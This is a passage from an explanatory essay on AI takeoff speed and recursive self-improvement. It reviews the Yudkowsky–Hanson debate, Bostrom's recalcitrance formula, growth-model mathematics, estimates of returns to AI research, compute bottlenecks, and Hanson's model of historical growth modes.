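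This reply makes the levels much harder to test. When Yudkowsky applied them to the history of life, he found it a matter of taste whether the first cells changed natural selection or were merely among its products. Hanson asked why anyone should worry about a future change to the optimizer if such changes did not cause past speedups. Yudkowsky answered that he needed only a loose fit with the data because he was asking easy questions, like whether anyone will find rabbit fossils in Precambrian rock. But biologists are sure that no one will because the theory of evolution has passed many harder tests, while Yudkowsky's theory of levels had not passed any.

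Hanson therefore had the stronger argument about history. The modest claim still stands, because it requires only that the pace of research depends on who or what does the research, and Hanson agreed that changes to an optimizer are probably more powerful than other innovations on average. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the incidental predictions both men made in their debate, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better and credits his policy of relying on concepts with a record of successful prediction. Those predictions were about the period before superintelligence, though, so they are weak evidence about what AI would do once it ran its own research.

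### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky argued more boldly that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself, progress should either slow to a halt or accelerate sharply. A gradual takeoff that people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared hitting it to flying through an extremely narrow "soft takeoff keyhole". He used "fast takeoff" to mean one that lasts weeks or hours.

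Yudkowsky gave examples of how self-improvement can stall. A compiler, which turns code into instructions for a computer, can make other programs faster. Run on its own code, it might speed itself up by 50 per cent once and never improve again. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb. It found some better ones, which helped it find a few more, and then it stopped making progress. Yudkowsky expected programmers to keep improving AI in the ordinary way until its improvements to itself were large enough to lead to many others.

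A simple model shows how narrow the range of conditions for a soft takeoff is. Suppose an AI's first doubling in research speed takes 18 months, as in the naive calculation, but each later doubling may need more research than the one before. For simplicity, the AI's speed rises only when it completes a doubling.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the 5th doubling | Time for the 10th doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
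|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 month | 1 day | 3 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1.9 times | 15 months | 11 months | 12 years |
| 2 times | 18 months | 18 months | 15 years |
| 2.1 times | 22 months | 28 months | 19 years |
| 3 times | 8 years | 58 years | 170 years |

When each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last, the added difficulty cancels out the added speed, and growth is exponential. If it needs less than that, each doubling takes less time and growth is singular, while if it needs more, each doubling takes longer. Yudkowsky is therefore right that steady growth requires an exact balance in the long run. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case for the same reason, though Ord points out that it looks unlikely partly because of the form of equation economists chose.

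The range that allows gradual growth is much wider if we only consider the next decade or two. A thousandfold improvement takes 12 years at 1.9 times and 19 years at 2.1 times, which is slow enough for people to follow. At 1.9 times, growth does eventually run away, but it might reach a real limit first.

Yudkowsky defended his claim by comparing speeds with temperatures. Nearly all of the universe is much too hot or too cold for people, so a place picked at random is almost certainly uninhabitable. He argued that a self-improving AI would likewise almost certainly be much too slow or much too fast to keep pace with us. But AI's starting speed would not be random. Phil Goetz, another commenter, noted that people would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and that AI would then depend on the human economy for its parts. It would therefore start at a human pace, and how fast it moved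 away from that pace would depend on the returns to research.

Progress could also continue even if the loop would die out by itself. Suppose every improvement that people make allows the AI to find another half as large, which leads to another half as large again, and so on. The improvements add up to twice what people would achieve alone. If each were instead nine-tenths as large as the one before, the total would be ten times as much. Progress would be two or ten times as fast for as long as people kept working, and would stop if they stopped. This outcome falls between stalling and exploding, and it doesn't require returns to diminish according to an exact law.

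Yudkowsky thought history came close to ruling out the necessary balance. Natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and the steps towards human intelligence did not seem to take exponentially longer each time. He acknowledged that intelligent designers might run into diminishing returns where evolution did not. This loophole matters a lot, because nobody knows how to compare the size of two steps in intelligence, and a search by mutation may be a poor guide to a search by AI researchers.

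### What diminishing returns would do to the loop

Goetz most directly challenged the bolder claim, arguing that knowledge compounds only while it spreads into new fields. Continued work on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, brings logarithmic returns, so maintaining the same output takes exponentially more resources. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would face the same diminishing returns.

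Whether this stops an explosion depends on what "the same output" means. If it means the same percentage gain, every row of the table after the first fits his description, because each doubling takes a fixed multiple of the research the previous one took. Yet growth still explodes when that multiple is 1.5 or 1.9. According to figures for 1971 to 2014, each doubling of chip density needed only about 15 per cent more research than the last. The chip industry still doesn't belong near the top of the table, because doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't make its designers work twice as fast.

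Goetz is right if "the same output" means a gain of the same absolute size. Suppose an AI's research speed rises by one unit each time the total amount of research ever done grows tenfold. To go from a speed of 10 to 11, the AI has to increase that total tenfold, which makes it only 10 per cent faster, so its self-improvement would soon become very slow.

Returns also depend on the search method. Michael Vassar observed in the same discussion that human chess players seem to gain rating points steadily as they practise, while programs need exponentially more computing power for the same gains. Yudkowsky explained that Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, whereas Kasparov had learned the regularities of the game. An AI that understood its own design might similarly get better returns than one that tried changes at random, but we can't infer from the chess comparison how much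 better.

Yudkowsky asked Goetz to name some other brake on growth and explain why the AI wouldn't remove it. He suspected that bureaucracy slows human economies, and thought an AI wouldn't have this problem. Goetz replied that nobody could settle the matter without calculation. He would accept that an explosion was probable, but he wanted to see equations with specific numbers before Yudkowsky called it almost inevitable. This was a fair demand, and Yudkowsky didn't meet it. He thought real self-improvement would involve too many jumps and bottlenecks for any equation to predict its course.

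### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom offered an equation in *Superintelligence*, though without the numbers:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled work that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that work it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The rate at which intelligence grows is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

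In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman treats intelligence as a kind of optimization power, so that *I* and *O* have the same units. He supposes that the system eventually does far more of the work than its human team. *O* is then roughly equal to *I*, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*R*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, as money does when interest is reinvested.

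The doubling time is about 0.7 times *R*, the time one unit of intelligence takes to add another. If *R* is ten years, the system doubles every seven years. If *R* is one month, it doubles about every three weeks and becomes a thousand times as intelligent in seven months. Growth is exponential in both cases, so a fast takeoff need not be superexponential. One commenter raised this against the keyhole argument, noting that no special growth rate separates slow from fast. The keyhole argument concerns whether growth rates rise or fall, which doesn't determine how high they are to begin with.

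With constant recalcitrance, percentage growth doesn't speed up when AI work takes over from human work. Suppose a team supplies 10 units of work, the system starts with 1, and recalcitrance is ten years. The system gains 1.1 units in the first year or so, which more than doubles its intelligence. After six years it does as much of the work as the team and gains 2 units a year, or 20 per cent of its intelligence. As the team's share shrinks further, the growth rate falls towards 10 per cent, even though the yearly gain keeps rising.

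For the growth rate to rise, recalcitrance has to fall as the system improves. In Hoffman's example, recalcitrance is 1/*I*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, so it halves whenever intelligence doubles. A team of fixed size working on the system then produces exponential growth at a steady rate, while the system working on itself produces singular growth. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, self-improvement gives only linear growth.

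If past exponential progress came from constant effort, then recalcitrance has been falling, and self-improvement should turn exponential growth into something much steeper. Bostrom mentioned Moore's law as a possible case, but noted that the effort behind it had been growing. Hoffman adds evidence from a range of industries with exponentially falling costs, where production doubles in less time than costs halve. This suggests that growing effort explains much of the progress, so the case for falling recalcitrance is weak.

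Hoffman also considers an AI that buys its hardware. If hardware and algorithms matter equally, the AI does best to spend half its effort earning money for hardware and half improving its algorithms, whatever the hardware costs. Its growth then depends partly on other people's chip factories, which may not speed up when the AI does.

Bostrom expected optimization power to rise during a takeoff, first because more people would join a promising project and later because the system would do more of the work. He also expected recalcitrance to fall or hold steady. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book, he concluded that the takeoff would probably take from minutes to a few years, though he could not rule out a slower one.

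Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance now look weaker. He suggested that a system with human-level intelligence could improve quickly by reading the internet or moving to more hardware. In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why developers would not have used such easy gains long before. Language model developers did use them early, training models on much of the internet and on huge numbers of chips well before the models could do a researcher's job. The same participant noted that these gains come only once, so the argument depends on the rise in optimization power. Bostrom did not estimate how large that rise would be or when the system would begin to do most of the work of improving itself.

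The formula can't supply those estimates, because it defines recalcitrance as whatever makes the equation true, and it yields a forecast only when someone measures how recalcitrance changes as AI improves. By 2013 Yudkowsky had similarly proposed that each side write down its curves for the returns on cognitive reinvestment and state which curves the historical record rules out.

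## When self-improvement grows faster than an exponential

Anyone who wants to draw a curve for self-improvement needs a rule for how fast an AI system improves at each level of ability. A power law is the simplest rule that lets growth slow down, hold steady or speed up:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

The ^ sign means "to the power of". *A* is the system's ability on some scale, *k* sets the initial pace, and *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. If *p* is 0, ability doesn't affect the pace of improvement, and growth is linear. If *p* is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. When ability doubles, the system improves 1.4 times as fast if *p* is 0.5 and 2.8 times as fast if *p* is 1.5. In the table, each case starts at *A* = 1 with *k* = 0.693 a year, the value at which the exponential doubles every year.

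| Years elapsed | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
| 2.9 | 4.0 | 7.5 | no finite value |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | – |

With *p* = 1.5, the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *kt*/2)², which reaches infinity when *kt* equals 2, after about 2.9 years. The first three doublings take 10, 7 and 5 months. With *p* = 0.5, they take 14, 20 and 29 months. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before, so if *p* is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and add up to a finite total.

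A value of *p* just above 1 makes little difference for a long time. With *p* = 1.01, *A* is about 1,300 after ten years instead of 1,024, and the singularity comes after 144 years. A forecast for the next decade therefore depends on how far *p* is above 1 and how fast progress is at the start.

### Research that gets harder as it succeeds

To estimate *p*, economists break it down into quantities that they can compare with past research. They usually start from an equation that Charles Jones, one of the economists behind "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", proposed in 1995:

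d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* now stands for the level of technology, *L* for the number of researchers and *δ* for the productivity of each. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers may duplicate each other's work or struggle to coordinate. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41 per cent. The exponent *β* is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *A* is raised to the power 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential.

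Automation changes *L*. Suppose AI does all the research, and let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. AI labour is then compute times efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

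If compute stays fixed, this is the power law again, with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose nothing is lost when researchers work in parallel. Then *r* is about 1.7 if each doubling of efficiency needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and about 0.6 if each needs three times as much.

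The same *r* can go with different values of *p*. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2, *p* is 1.1 and each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.25, *r* is still 1.2, but *p* is 1.05 and each doubling takes only 3 per cent less time. Whether growth speeds up depends on *r*, and *p* determines how sharply it does so. Papers on the subject use the letter *r* for both quantities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent of the power law, which is *p* here, while Forethought uses it for the returns to research, so a reported *r* of 1.2 means something different in each.

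Ord also notes that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming smarter and presumably would if that sped up progress.

### How large *r* might be

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that *r* could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research (*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Davidson and Houlden (2025) followed with a simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* To estimate *r*, they compared the growth of AI research labour with the resulting software improvements, then adjusted for scarce compute and for AI researchers that get smarter as well as more numerous. They put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median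 of 1.2.

At the low end of this range, 0.4, progress would slow down soon after AI took over research, while at the high end, 3.6, it would accelerate sharply. Davidson and Houlden give a 60 per cent chance that progress would speed up, at least at first. They spread their probability evenly over the logarithm of *r* across the range, which puts 58 per cent of it above 1. The 60 per cent figure therefore reflects their uncertainty about *r* and isn't further evidence. Both Forethought papers also draw heavily on the same earlier set of estimates, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

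The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden expect this to make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. They hold compute fixed and assume that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limit. They also assume that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency, reaching zero at that limit.

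Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. They think progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

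At the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. An *r* that starts at 1.2 and falls steadily towards zero drops below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. If software can improve ten-billion-fold, progress accelerates over roughly the first 50-fold improvement and then slows. But even if the growth rate never rises again after the jump, software that improves eight times as fast makes eight years of software progress in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this counts as four years of total progress. Someone who doubts that *r* is above 1 could therefore still expect very fast progress for a year.

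It is unclear how far estimates of *r* can be trusted. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree mainly because they lack strong evidence, and that empirical work so far has used flawed data and models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes two errors with opposite effects. Some earlier analyses assumed software progress that was too slow, and correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. But they also ignored that some innovations pay off mainly in large training runs, which makes progress harder to sustain without more compute. Much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may also come from better data.

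### Scarce compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes chips. If an AI company suddenly had a million more researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. How much a shortage of chips would limit an intelligence explosion depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with an "elasticity of substitution". The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows but compute stays fixed, assuming that the two matter equally at the start.

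| AI labour, compared with the start | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the research effort. As effort neared that limit, ideas would keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate would fall. An explosion would then be possible only if new ideas made further ideas much easier to find. In that case a fixed team of humans could also produce an explosion, which nobody has seen in any field. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, at which scarce compute weakens the feedback loop but never stops it.

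Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and chips as relative prices changed, since a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift its spending a lot. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

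OpenAI's use of compute gives some support to those who expect experiments to be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90 per cent to experiments. A company would be unlikely to buy so many chips for experiments if its researchers could do as well by thinking harder. But this shows only that experiments are valuable at today's mix of people and chips, not what a company would do if expert labour became thousands of times as plentiful. Automated researchers might design more informative experiments, catch mistakes before running them or learn more from small models.

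There is some historical evidence that holding compute fixed would slow software progress less than it seems. The experiments that matter most may be those nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If a company gets ten times as many chips but also trains its largest model with ten times as much compute, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Software kept improving while both grew, so if these experiments do matter most, it improved without a growing supply of them. However, researchers did have a rapidly growing supply of smaller experiments, and nobody has separated the contributions of large and small experiments.

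Compute may also limit progress through the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms made pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. Cunningham's group illustrates what this could mean with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With training compute of 1,000, raising algorithm quality from 100 to 1,000 makes the AI ten times as capable. Raising it from 1,000 to a million has no effect until someone builds a bigger cluster of chips.

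Cunningham and colleagues also reply that companies may have discovered algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The past bias towards large scale would then reflect researchers' goals rather than a limit on what is possible. The leading companies have never had a long period of fixed compute, so past data can't show which explanation is right.

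An experiment could help more than another decade of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI labour instead of human labour in the trial, or asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

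### The wait for a successor

Training time is the other main limit on the speed of self-improvement. A better training algorithm helps with further research only once someone has used it to train a better model. If designing and training a successor takes six months, this feedback can happen only twice a year, no matter how quickly the AI has new ideas.

More efficient software can shorten this wait. If software becomes 100 times as efficient, a company can use the whole gain to train a stronger model in the same time, or it can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a tenth of the time, which would cut a three-month run to nine days. Davidson and Houlden tested a variant of their simulation in which some software progress goes into faster training, and their broad conclusions held. Developers can also make some improvements without training a new model, by fine-tuning an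 existing one or improving its "scaffold", the software that gives it tools and instructions.

These faster loops may run out of improvements. Ord notes that redesigning a scaffold can take seconds, designing a better pretraining method takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. An AI that keeps rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model will probably find some gains and then stop improving. Training time can also fall only to some practical minimum. A self-improving AI would have to switch back to the slower loops once it had used up the faster ones.

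So training time is a weaker argument against acceleration than it first appears, but a strong argument against endless acceleration. Ord's main results concern the difference between acceleration and endless acceleration.

### Superexponential growth without a singularity

Superexponential growth does not always lead to a singularity, where *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. It always does under the power law, but Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. He replaces the power of *A* with any function *f*(*A*), so that d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). Growth is superexponential if the percentage growth rate, *f*(*A*)/*A*, eventually exceeds every fixed level. A small step of size d*A* takes time d*A*/*f*(*A*), and there is a singularity only if the times for all the steps from the starting point to infinity add up to a finite total.

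Growth at the rate *A* × log *A* is superexponential but does not produce a singularity. The percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*, so the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, and these times have no finite sum. If the rate is *A* × (log *A*)² instead, the *n*th doubling takes 12/*n*² months. The doublings then take 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75 months and so on, which add up to less than 20 months, so growth reaches a singularity.

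Growth at the rate *A* × log *A* could plausibly occur. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the field grows because there are more colleagues to learn from. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of *A*, the field grows at this rate. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form for a similar reason and because it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. But even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of this narrow range, so the possibility would be mainly of theoretical interest if AI improved continuously.

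AI improves in steps rather than continuously, though, because each system helps build the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If each generation adds *A*² to the current ability *A*, then ability starting at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. With a generation time of six months, this growth is extremely fast, but ability is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. The corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity at six months, when the stepwise system has only gone from 1 to 2.

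Continuous equations are good approximations when the steps are very short. In Ord's example, a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker produces a howl that rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and people often don't notice the steps. But an AI generation may take months, and an equation in which each improvement feeds back instantly leaves out the most important delay.

With a fixed generation time, a singularity is impossible however much each generation adds. The same is true if the generation time shrinks towards some minimum above zero. Ord proves that a singularity requires two things:

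- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The improvements must add up to infinity, so that ability doesn't level off.

Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the generation time shrinks as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while each generation multiplies ability by two to the power of its current level. The improvements soon become enormous, but the times have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. Now suppose each generation adds the same amount of ability but takes half as long as the one before. The system then passes every finite level of ability by a definite date.

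Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each generation takes a year and successive generations are 2, then 4, then 16 times as able as their predecessors, the doubling time shrinks because later generations contain more doublings. But the system can't have a singularity, because each generation still takes a year. Falling doubling times show that growth is superexponential, but whether it could be singular depends on the generation time.

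A few months of rapid progress may not show whether growth is hyperbolic. If AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, someone who knew only the power law would conclude that growth was hyperbolic and calculate the date of the singularity. But those figures also fit a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. Ability would then grow roughly as an exponential of *t*², which has no singularity.

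More data of the same kind couldn't confirm or rule out singular growth, because that depends on what happens at every higher level of ability, and measurements only cover a finite range. A system could follow *p* = 1.5 until it was a million times as able and then slow down, or it could start slower and follow *p* = 1.5 only after that point. Ord still counts *p* above 1 over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and *p* below 1 as limited evidence against it. He recommends that AI companies track and report how long their generations take, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

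No real system reaches infinity, and the distinction makes little difference to somebody who wants to know whether AI could become a thousand times as capable within a year, because growth can be that fast without being singular. Ord similarly points out that if self-improvement simply made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without changing the shape of the curve. His results are most useful against forecasts that treat a predicted singularity as a reason to expect the steepest part of the curve to continue almost to its end.

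### From human speed to machine speed

A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect of a minimum generation time. As in the calculation that Yudkowsky came to consider naive, AI takes over the work of speeding up computers from human engineers, and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes two years. The last two columns add an illustrative minimum of three months per doubling.

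| Doubling | Takes (no floor) | Finished in year | Takes (with floor) | Finished in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 2 | 24 months | 2 |
| 2nd | 12 months | 3 | 12 months | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 3.875 | 3 months | 4 |
| 6th | 3 weeks | 3.94 | 3 months | 4.25 |

Without the floor, infinitely many doublings fit into the first four years. With it, computers are 32 times as fast after four years and then double in speed every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. Growth is exponential again, but at eight times the original rate. After six years computers are about 8,000 times as fast as at the start, whereas human engineers working at the old pace would have made them 8 times as fast.

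This loop would face many obstacles in real chip-making. Sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more researchers and money, and factories take time to build even if the designs are ready. Moravec later showed that the argument doesn't depend on exponential progress in chips. The generation times still add up to a finite total if the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

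Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly follow a similar course, which he divides into four phases. At first, human researchers set the pace and ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls from human towards machine timescales, so the growth rate rises and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time is about as short as it can get, ability grows exponentially again, much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as ability approaches a ceiling, completing an S-shaped curve. The ceiling might come from the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or from a lack of training data, so it could be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

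The fast exponential phase depends on every generation improving by the same percentage. Yudkowsky calls this kind of exact balance unlikely in his keyhole argument. If ideas get harder to find, each generation may improve by a smaller percentage than the last, and growth will slow well before the ceiling. If the percentage rises, growth stays superexponential even though the generation time has stopped falling. Ord accepts that other patterns are possible. The floor on generation time is easier to defend, since it requires only that some necessary part of building a better AI always takes time.

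### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress has already become self-sustaining. By this they mean that its growth rate would keep rising even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if:

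returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor, *r*, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, which makes *r* equal to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that algorithms have to become roughly 15 per cent more efficient to raise the score by one point. With *r* at 1, this takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if an AI that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least that much.

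Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit for engineers. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9 per cent figure, while reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough, but is getting stronger and could cross the threshold soon.

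Some errors in this calculation make the loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and engineering productivity is only part of research effort. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points don't match the fourfold gain exactly.

The assumed value of *r* matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7 per cent, below their estimate of the actual gain. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers *r* and raises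 the threshold again. The conclusion that the loop is too weak is reasonable given the data, but plausible changes to a single input reverse it.

An experiment by METR gives more direct evidence that the loop is weak. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their results with those of human contributors. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further gain. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but its returns fell much more slowly. The experiment covered one task, and Cunningham and colleagues show results from a single run of the agent, but the results suggest that running more copies of the same AI is a poor substitute for a better one.

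AI could also improve one part of the process until another part limits further progress. Suppose training an AI involves two necessary steps that each use half the compute. If AI researchers make one of them use almost no compute, training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", which end unless AI also starts to improve the remaining step. AI could similarly become much better at writing algorithms and solving mathematical problems, where it can check its answers easily, without improving as much at most other work.

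Economic feedback loops have the opposite effect. A more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which help make a still more capable AI. These loops are slower than the software loop, but they add to its strength, so together they could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. The simulations that hold compute fixed leave out these economic loops.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

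reproduction number = *χ* × *a*/*σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, *χ* (chi) is the share of that benefit that makes it through testing and training into the next system, and *σ* (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, half of this reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 2 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5, and each gain leads to a larger one. If only a quarter of the benefit reaches the next system, the number is 0.75 and the effect dies away. When AI does all the research in the power-law model and the full benefit reaches the next system, *a* is *λ* and *σ* is *β*, so the reproduction number is *r*.

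The formula doesn't include the speed of research. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or more human researchers speed up progress but also bring harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number stays the same. AI progress can therefore be rapid while the number is below 1, or look ordinary just after it rises above 1. Once it is above 1, the delay before an improvement reaches the next system limits how quickly gains can compound. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra gain can't double faster than about every ten months, however much research the company does.

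Burtsev uses a set of scenarios to show how much the strength of feedback could matter. He assumes that without feedback, AI would take 72 years to get from roughly human-level ability to a much higher level he calls superintelligence. Feedback too weak to push the number above 1 still cuts this to 53 years. Stronger feedback cuts it to 12 years, 2.7 years or less than six months. In all these cases the number eventually falls below 1 as AI approaches the limits of its current design, unless a new discovery raises those limits. Burtsev had no data to estimate the feedback strengths and chose them to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the scenarios can't be used to judge which outcome is likely.

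In his model, gains can also spread between companies, so measuring the loop inside one company may not be enough. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7, but every gain at one also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1.

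## Whether past economic growth is a guide

Nobody has watched AI improve itself for long enough to fit a reliable curve. World output has a much longer record, and it also grows through feedback, because a larger economy supports more people, who find more ways to enlarge it. Output once took thousands of years to double and now takes about twenty, so its growth rate has increased. Researchers disagree about whether this happened in a few big steps or continuously, and about whether either pattern applies to AI.

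### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a series of exponentials. Output grows at a steady rate for a long time, and then a faster way of growing takes over. For most of the period, Hanson had to infer output from population, which works because most people lived close to subsistence until recently.

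| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | How much it multiplied output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 480 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 590 times so far |

The model dates industry late because its formula for joining the modes lets a new mode either replace the old one abruptly or blend with it. Farming replaced foraging abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for land and labour. Industry has blended with the older economy, and in the model it only began to contribute more than that economy in about 2020. During the blend, output takes longer than 6.3 years to double.

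Hanson suggested that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. It could then grow for a long time as a small, fast sector before it noticeably affected total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output at that time took about a century to double.

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next change of mode resembled earlier ones, including the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The economy would then double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier change the next one matched. At 2.3 weeks, it would grow about seven-million-fold in a year. He thought such a change likely within a century, if faster growth is possible.

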